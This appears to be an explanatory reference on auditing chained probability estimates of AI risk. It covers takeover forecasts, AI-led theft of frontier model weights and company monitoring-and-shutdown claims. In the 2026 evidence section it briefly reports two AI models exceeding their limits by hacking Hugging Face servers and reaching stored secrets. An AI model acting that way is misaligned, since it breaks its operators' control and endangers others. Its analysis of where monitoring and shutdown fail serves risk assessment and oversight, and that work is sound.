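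Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms, beginning with a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But in that version any one premise is enough to avoid catastrophe, so it is the original chain with each probability subtracted from 100%. The restatement can show whether the wording affected his estimates, but it doesn't address Soares's objection.

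A better test would be to write the two lists separately, for the same outcome and the same date, and check that the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it add up to 100%, as they must. Someone who got 5% from one list and 41% from the other would have 54% unaccounted for, so at least one list must contain a serious mistake.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so if every probability in a chain is correct given the earlier steps, the product is correct too, however many steps there are. Some defenders of multiplying the steps joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule itself is false. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes and others accept that people often treat optional steps as required, or fail to imagine the earlier steps coming true. They object when someone names the fallacy instead of finding the mistake.

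At the end of his post on the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky calls an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of it, but he doesn't say which of Kaufman's numbers are wrong. Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes the fallacy more modestly, as a way to get a prediction wrong.

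A reader of Yudkowsky's post offered a more useful criticism, explaining which of Kaufman's estimates should change and in which direction. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that someone would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that happened, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. The later steps would then be more likely to succeed, including the development of technology to revive people. Kaufman said he had made a newer version of his model, which left out steps he thought very likely to succeed and gave less weight to unspecified problems.

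Another reader, who took part in a large forecasting contest called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time. This is only one person's memory, but it counts against the idea that the method always misleads. Arbital's later account, *Multiple stage fallacy*, is more cautious than Yudkowsky's post and calls the fallacy "purported".

Carlsmith's defence is that forecasting a catastrophe directly, or with very few premises, has problems too, because it can hide how many things have to happen first. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

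### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6% estimate

The argument resumed when Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed the book in which Soares and Yudkowsky argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die. Bentham's Bulldog went through five ways the world might escape an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, and put the chance of such a catastrophe at 2.6%.

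He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such an AI. If somebody does, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training is enough to align it, and if it isn't, a 70% chance that further research solves the problem. These three stages leave a risk of 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 8.1%. The last two stages, one of which is people shutting AI down in response to an alarming failure, reduce the risk to 2.6%, so together they must prevent about two thirds of the remaining catastrophes.

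A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied that all three criticisms applied to the estimate. The third stage is the best example. At that stage, the reader has to assume that ordinary training has already failed to align the AI, but some of the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gave for expecting research to succeed involved more of the same training. If removing those reasons lowered the chance of success from 70% to 40%, the final risk would double to 5.2%.

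The researcher also pointed to other routes to disaster, including deliberate misuse and a gradual loss of human control. Bentham's Bulldog had already estimated misuse separately, at 8%. The 2.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of the total risk from superintelligence.

Some of the dispute was about what the stages meant. Bentham's Bulldog had written that "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers) would probably be enough to align AI. The researcher criticized that method at length. A reader then pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog seemed to mean current alignment methods in general, and the researcher conceded that, if so, much of the criticism might fail. The two sides couldn't usefully compare probabilities for this stage until they agreed on which methods it covered.

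The researcher's reply also counted steps. An alarming AI failure would save the world only if the AI is frightening, people notice, they join together to stop it, they win, and they keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. This is a reasonable way to question an optimistic stage of an argument, but the same three objections apply to it.

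Choosing a number that seems reasonable for every step can also exaggerate a risk. The researcher imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% seems reasonable for a distant year such as 2093. Multiplied together, those yearly chances imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century.

### A ten-step chain from 2023

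Most of these steps are decades away or impossible to check. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) offers a better test because its first steps are technical and can already be partly checked. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

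The forecast is about AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that is in wide use by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person wouldn't count if it were very expensive to run.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | Great progress on computer-based work, but not shown for nearly all work |
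| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Happened for some mathematics and programming |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% | Not shown across nearly all work |
| Cheap, capable robots become common | 60% | Not yet |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Unsettled, since the amount needed is unknown |
| Regulation, caution by AI itself, war, pandemics and depressions don't prevent it | 38% for all five | Can't be settled yet |

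Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They admit that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but respond to two of Yudkowsky's criticisms. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes, and that they estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, they expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories much faster than we do today, but also to face a higher risk of war and strict regulation.

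They don't answer the criticism about avoiding high probabilities. One of their principles is to avoid extreme confidence without a good argument, such as a law of physics. They apply it to each step but end up 99.6% confident that the steps won't all happen. They also say that a combined probability above 10% requires probabilities for the steps that "feel unreasonably high". The ten steps would have to average about 79%, which isn't obviously unreasonable for steps such as avoiding a severe depression.

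Even so, this criticism explains little of the paper's result. If none of the five possible disruptions could happen, the final probability would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%. The 16% for running costs and the 40% for fast learning together lower it much more, so those are the estimates to examine.

### What had happened by late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could learn quickly enough, because people learn most skills by practising them in order over 20 to 30 years. They write that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. If AI had to learn every job this way, even human-level algorithms might not produce AI chemists and lawyers until 2073.

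That obstacle is already gone for some work. In September 2026, as Todd reports, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, when the answers are easy to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that these are the easiest cases. They had already noted that AI learned chess and Go quickly because a computer can play millions of games and see at once who won. Work in mathematics and programming can also be checked quickly, but baking a soufflé and most physical jobs can't.

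Someone who thinks the first two steps are complete should also revise the other eight numbers, which would give a total of only 1.7% if left alone. Running costs and chip production both depend on how much computing AGI needs, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were so unsure of this amount that their main range covered eight powers of ten. If better algorithms reduced it, both steps would become easier. Raising the probability of low enough running costs to 50% and of sufficient chip production to 80% would bring the total to 9%. These two probabilities are invented, but they show how one discovery can change the total by affecting several steps.

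AI's contribution to AI research is therefore important evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic that AI would rapidly speed up progress in hardware. They also cited an older survey, in which researchers expected AI to take longest to learn AI research, as a sign that scenarios where AI improves itself were less likely. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided evidence that AI was already accelerating research on models, though not on chips.

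*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how METR estimated that progress had doubled. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

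Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. AI helps mainly with software, while progress also depends on computing power, so doubling overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the software speedup. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. The figure is very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees reported informally.

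This evidence is a particular problem for Marcus's argument. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and wrote that everything later in *AI 2027* depended on this happening on time. It isn't clear that it did, because METR thinks factors other than AI probably caused more of the acceleration in late 2025 than AI did. By late 2026, however, AI was clearly advancing AI research and the speed-up was ahead of the story's schedule, so the possible delay in the first step didn't push back the next.

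| Condition in Marcus's article | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI truly advances AI research | Happened, though perhaps not by the end of 2025 |
| Agents become reliable | Not shown, since much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers |
| Developers invent "neuralese" | Not shown by METR's public findings |
| Governments make the choices in the story | At least one, China's merging of its AI companies, was late |
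| AI turns on people, and they lose without a fight | Has not happened |

Because Marcus never listed his eight conditions, nobody can say exactly how many have come true. If the speed-up of AI research was one of them, removing it raises the probability only to about one in 1.3 billion. He treats the conditions as independent, so in his calculation one coming true doesn't make any of the others more likely. If companies achieved the speed-up without neuralese, neuralese may not have been a necessary step.

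### Errors in both directions

The evidence so far suggests that Marcus's number is far too low as a probability of AI takeover, and that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders underestimated at least one early step. They could still be right that transformative AGI won't arrive by 2043, because robots, costs and politics remain obstacles. Carlsmith's original 5% was probably somewhat low by his own standards, since he described it as a lower bound and later doubled it. But each of the common mistakes can also be made in the opposite direction, which makes the multiplied probability too high.

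| Makes the product too low | Makes the product too high |
|---|---|
| Forgetting that earlier steps make a later one more likely | Forgetting that earlier steps make a later one less likely, for example by causing a backlash |
| Giving 95% to a step that deserves 99.6% | Giving 5% to a step that deserves 0.1% |
| Requiring a step that the outcome doesn't need | Leaving out a step that the outcome does need |

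A total that ignores other routes to the outcome is too low, but adding them carelessly can overcorrect. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD points out that small overestimates add up when someone lists many ways for an outcome to happen. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a total of about 40%, but if each should be 1%, the total is about 10%. TFD notes that people rarely do this calculation and more often say only that a risk has many possible causes, which makes the overestimate harder to see.

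Underestimating the probability of each step makes AI look safer than it is when the steps lead to a catastrophe, but more dangerous than it is when they lead to safety, as in a plan that needs alignment research, cooperation and security all to succeed.

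## How can a chained risk argument be audited step by step?

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s similarly had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened from the chances of smaller failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large project to do this with event trees and fault trees, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Drawing either kind of diagram means including the branches that a simple chain leaves out.

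### Event trees and fault trees

A chained risk argument is one path through an event tree with the other paths removed. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Each branch has a conditional probability. Suppose a burglar has a 10% chance of getting past a lock and then a 30% chance of avoiding the alarm. The burglary succeeds 3% of the time, the alarm stops it 7% of the time, and the lock stops it 90% of the time. These add up to 100%, so the analyst can see that no case is missing.

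A fault tree works backwards from the outcome. The analyst asks what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those things. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, so the tree can include alternative routes to a disaster. If two independent causes each have a 10% chance, the outcome has a 1% chance with an "and" gate and a 19% chance with an "or" gate.

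Both methods work best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is hard for AI that people use for almost anything. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore proposes searching for hazards methodically instead of selecting the ones people usually cite. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate how many people attempt an attack, how often they try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They then ask experts how much AI would change each figure.

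### The branches people don't miss

A tree can be incomplete. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about a car that won't start, which they also describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

The researchers showed people a fault tree with six kinds of cause, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a branch for "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Some saw a tree with three of the six causes removed, so their estimate for "other" should have risen to cover the missing ones.

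| Who judged the tree | Causes removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" after removal | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, but they gave "other" less than half the share it should have received. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Leaving a branch out of the tree can therefore make a risk estimate too low.

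Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure what belongs under "other", or they trust whoever drew the tree. The original study, reprinted as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012), also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. An auditor can therefore influence the numbers by choosing where to add detail.

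### An eight-part audit

The following audit is this reference's own proposal. Its parts come from established methods, but nobody has tested the combination.

| What the auditor does | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| States the outcome, with a deadline and a threshold | Forecasting tournaments |
| Lists the steps and marks which are necessary | Event trees |
| Adds other routes, and points where someone could stop the chain | Fault trees and event trees |
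| Gives each step a range, assuming the earlier steps have happened | Quantitative risk models |
| Calculates each step's share of the total surprisal | Information theory |
| Finds the step whose uncertainty changes the result most | Reliability engineering |
| Records the evidence for each step alone | Safety cases |
| Decides in advance what would change each estimate | Maintenance of risk models |

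Murray and colleagues have useful rules for choosing the steps. They leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, and steps that could fail only for a reason already counted. They also stop splitting a step when experts can judge it better as a whole, for instance when there are good records of how often a type of attack succeeds but none of how often each stage does.

### Will AI steal a frontier model?

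State of AI Report has an open forecast, due for grading in 2027, that an AI-led cyberattack on a leading lab will steal all the weights of a closed frontier model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a complete copy and enough computers can run the model. A risk argument might include the further step that large-scale harm follows.

Both halves need a definition. "AI-led" could mean that AI carried out most of the attack without direction, and the deadline could be the end of October 2027. The auditor could define large-scale harm using a threshold from California's law on frontier AI, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The lab's own losses shouldn't count, or the theft alone might pass the threshold. The harm must also be one that would not have happened without the stolen model, and it needs its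 own deadline, such as the end of 2029.

The forecast needs some steps that the longer story doesn't. State of AI Report can record a hit only if the theft becomes public and investigators establish that AI led it. The theft could be just as dangerous if neither happened, so the audit of the longer story leaves out public confirmation.

All the probabilities in this example are invented to show the method. Each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

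| Step | Best guess | Range | Share of surprisal | Whole chain if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can carry out most of a long attack by itself | 90% | 80–97% | 2% | 0.12–0.15% |
| Such an attack targets a leading lab's weights in time | 50% | 30–75% | 10% | 0.08–0.20% |
| It gets all the weights out | 10% | 3–25% | 35% | 0.04–0.34% |
| The thieves can run the model and use it freely | 60% | 40–80% | 8% | 0.09–0.18% |
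| Their use of it causes large-scale harm | 5% | 0.5–25% | 45% | 0.01–0.68% |

The theft has a probability of 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.10, or 4.5%, and the whole chain about 0.14%. The total surprisal is 9.5 bits, and the final step contributes 4.3 of them. An article mostly about whether AI can hack would focus on a step that contributes only 2% of the surprisal.

The last column shows where better information would help most. Moving the final step from the bottom to the top of its range multiplies the result by 50, while doing the same for AI's hacking ability multiplies it by only 1.2. A large share of surprisal doesn't always mean that a step needs more research. If a story required a fair coin to land heads, the coin would add one bit of surprisal, but research couldn't improve on the 50% estimate. Engineers have long ranked the parts of a fault tree in similar ways. *Fault trees for decision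 making in systems analysis* describes IMPORTANCE, a computer program that does this.

Multiplying best guesses can also give too low an answer when some plausible values for a step are far above the best guess. Suppose the auditor thinks 0.5%, 5% and 25% are equally plausible values for the final step. The probability to use is their average, about 10%, rather than the middle value of 5%. This doubles the result to 0.27%.

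Murray and colleagues combine the ranges by using a computer to draw random values from them thousands of times, but a rough calculation is enough here. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the right value, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and has errors unrelated to those in the other ranges, the 80% range for the whole chain runs from about 0.007% to 0.7%. A fair summary of this audit would be "probably well below 1%", not "0.135%".

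### Other routes, and ways to stop it

The same harm could follow if people led the theft. A rival could also copy a model's abilities without taking the weights, by training another model on its outputs. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that a flaw in an OpenAI system let researchers move reasoning traces (the working a model produces before it answers) between models. This could make such copying cheaper.

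Suppose human-led theft has a 3% chance of happening and, like AI-led theft, a 3% chance of causing harm if it does. Suppose copying has a 30% chance of happening and a 1% chance of causing harm if it does. Ignoring the small overlap, the three routes together have about a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and AI-led theft accounts for only a quarter of that. A government worried about the harm would then be wrong to protect only the weights.

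The chain could stop if defenders notice the attack, the thieves lack computers, or the police find them before they do much damage. The auditor should count each of these obstacles once. If the 10% for getting the weights out already reflects the chance that defenders notice, a separate "nobody notices" step would count that obstacle twice.

The availability of similar models also matters for the final step. If the best open models are only a few months behind, a stolen model gives the thieves only a few months' advantage. The theft is then less likely to have been necessary for any harm they do, although a few months could be enough to cause harm.

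### Evidence from 2026

The estimate for AI's hacking ability should have changed during 2026. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that fully autonomous attacks were still limited because AI couldn't reliably complete long sequences of steps (described in TechInformed, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*). In July, OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, 2026).

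*The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that agents can now do complex cybersecurity work on their own. But it describes their progress as the continuation of a long trend rather than a sudden jump. An auditor who had extrapolated that trend would have had less to revise after July.

The breach is weaker evidence about stealing weights. A lab may guard its weights more closely than stored secrets, and the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the case is an imperfect guide to what an outsider's AI could do. If an auditor responded to the breach by raising AI's hacking ability from 50% to 90% and the chance of getting the weights out from 5% to 10%, the probability of the theft would rise from 1.3% to 4.5%, and that of the whole chain from 0.04% to 0.14%.

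The chance of large-scale harm after a theft would still be 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give a test that explains why. They ask whether evidence is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, and one measure they discuss is

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) / (P(E|C) + P(E|not C)),

where E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose a breach like July's had a 30% chance of happening if AI can carry out long attacks, and a 3% chance if it can't. The measure is then 0.82, close to its maximum of 1. But the breach was about equally likely whether or not criminals with a stolen model would go on to cause a disaster, so for that claim the measure is close to zero.

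A confirmed theft would raise the chance of harm by this route from 0.14% to 3%. This is the largest increase that the 1/P(A) limit allows, because the route requires the theft. Most of the uncertainty would remain, because the 3% depends on two estimates that the theft would not test. Controlled studies of how much a model without safeguards helps people do dangerous things would be more informative, as would evidence of what criminals have done with open models of similar ability.

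### Deciding in advance what would change the estimates

Jackson and colleagues report that experts at a workshop on AI risk wanted a record of the assumptions behind each estimate. The experts also wanted revisions when important evidence appears, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. For the theft example, the record might include these entries, again with invented numbers:

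| New evidence | Estimate it changes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| In an authorised test, an AI agent gets a lab's complete weights | The attack gets all the weights out | 10% → 25% |
| Nobody reports an AI-led attempt by July 2027 | An attack targets the weights in time | 50% → 30% |
| A careful study finds that a model without safeguards gives criminals little extra help | Their use of it causes large-scale harm | 5% → 2% |

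The auditor's planned changes to an estimate must average to zero, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose the estimate is 5% today, and the auditor would lower it to 2% if the study found a little help. If the auditor thinks the study is equally likely to find a little help or a lot, then a finding of a lot must raise the estimate to 8%, because the average of 2% and 8% is 5%. An auditor who would raise the estimate after one result but leave it unchanged after the other has made a mistake.

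### Auditing a reassuring chain

The claim that monitoring will catch a problem and developers will then stop is also a chain, and every part has to work. Companies sometimes make such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) analyse an invented example in which a company claims it could detect a new type of attack and take its AI offline within seven days.

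That claim depends on the company's monitoring, its review of the safety case and its emergency shutdown. Barrett and colleagues give these three stages illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. The claim also depends on four assumptions, including that there are no delays between the stages and that shutdown tests resemble a real emergency. Including all four assumptions lowers the probability to about 20%.

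Multiplying in this way assumes that the parts are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

doubt in the whole claim ≤ doubt in part 1 + doubt in part 2 + … + doubt in part n.

If each of seven parts is 90% certain, the doubts add up to 70%, so the whole claim is at least 30% certain. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 48%. If the parts always succeeded or failed together, the whole claim would be 90% certain. In the company's example, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so adding them doesn't guarantee any minimum above zero, but that doesn't mean the shutdown would fail. To be 95% sure of a claim with seven parts, a company would have to be about 99.3% sure of each one.

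Here is an audit of the simpler claim about monitoring, with invented probabilities. The outcome being assessed is that, once an AI system starts doing something dangerous inside a company, the company stops it before it causes large-scale harm.

| Step | Probability | Share of surprisal | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers what the AI is doing | 90% | 11% | A search for unmonitored systems |
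| It raises an alarm in time | 80% | 23% | Tests with planted misbehaviour |
| Staff recognise that the alarm is serious | 85% | 17% | Unannounced drills |
| The company decides to stop the AI | 70% | 37% | Earlier decisions to stop at a high cost |
| Stopping it works | 90% | 11% | Realistic shutdown tests |

The product is 39%. The decision to stop contributes the most surprisal, and better monitoring software wouldn't improve that decision. In their example, Barrett and colleagues similarly consider that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. A successful shutdown test shows that the switch works, but is poor evidence that executives would use it while a competitor was catching up. Recognising an alarm can also be difficult. Slovic and colleagues note that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems during the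 1979 accident.

The 39% is not the probability of avoiding disaster, because the AI might fail by itself or someone outside the company might intervene. The company might also get several chances to stop the AI. With three independent chances, it would succeed 77% of the time. But a company that is unwilling to stop the AI the first time will probably be unwilling the other times. If its willingness is the same each time and only the other steps vary, the probability falls to 64%.

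Shared causes matter even more when a company relies on several safeguards, any one of which would be enough. If five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. A single cause that disables all of them 1% of the time makes total failure about a thousand times more likely. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were not kept apart. Safeguards that all rely on the same AI model could have a similar weakness.

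### How an audit can mislead

The numbers may look more precise than they are. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the true value falls outside 20–50% of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study's margins of error were too small, but couldn't tell by how much.

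Many people who work on safety cases distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods for measuring confidence and only one had a positive view. A test by Murray and colleagues was slightly more encouraging. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. But this was only one person, in a field with many past attacks to learn from. Nobody has comparable experience of disasters caused by stolen frontier models, so a false estimate for that step would be much harder to spot.

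Adding detail to a risk model can make it harder to account for how its quantities are related. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, while ten have 45. Most current models of AI risk treat the quantities as independent, even though an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. The auditor should raise the estimate for a later step if success in an earlier one would suggest that the AI is capable.

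Missing routes are harder to correct, because an auditor can't estimate the probability of something nobody has thought of. For this reason, experts at the workshop suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend marking gaps in an unfinished argument with the label "something missing here". An auditor can do the same in a risk argument and give the gap its own range. The fault-tree experiment suggests that the first guess for this range will be too small. The students would have had to multiply their estimates for "other" by about three, and the mechanics by two. Those factors apply to cars and may be wrong for AI.

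Auditors can also choose steps that suit the conclusion they want. They can make the theft story look unlikely by splitting its steps into many smaller ones and estimating each cautiously, or make it look likely by adding many vague routes to harm.

Splitting a step shouldn't change the total surprisal, so as a partial check, the auditor should estimate the step as a whole before splitting it and explain any difference. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend building a case for the opposite conclusion. For the theft story, a second auditor could list what would have to go right for the weights to stay safe, without seeing the first auditor's numbers. The two auditors' probabilities should add up to 100%, as with Carlsmith's chain. Jackson and colleagues say an organisation shouldn't audit a developer to which it also sells services.
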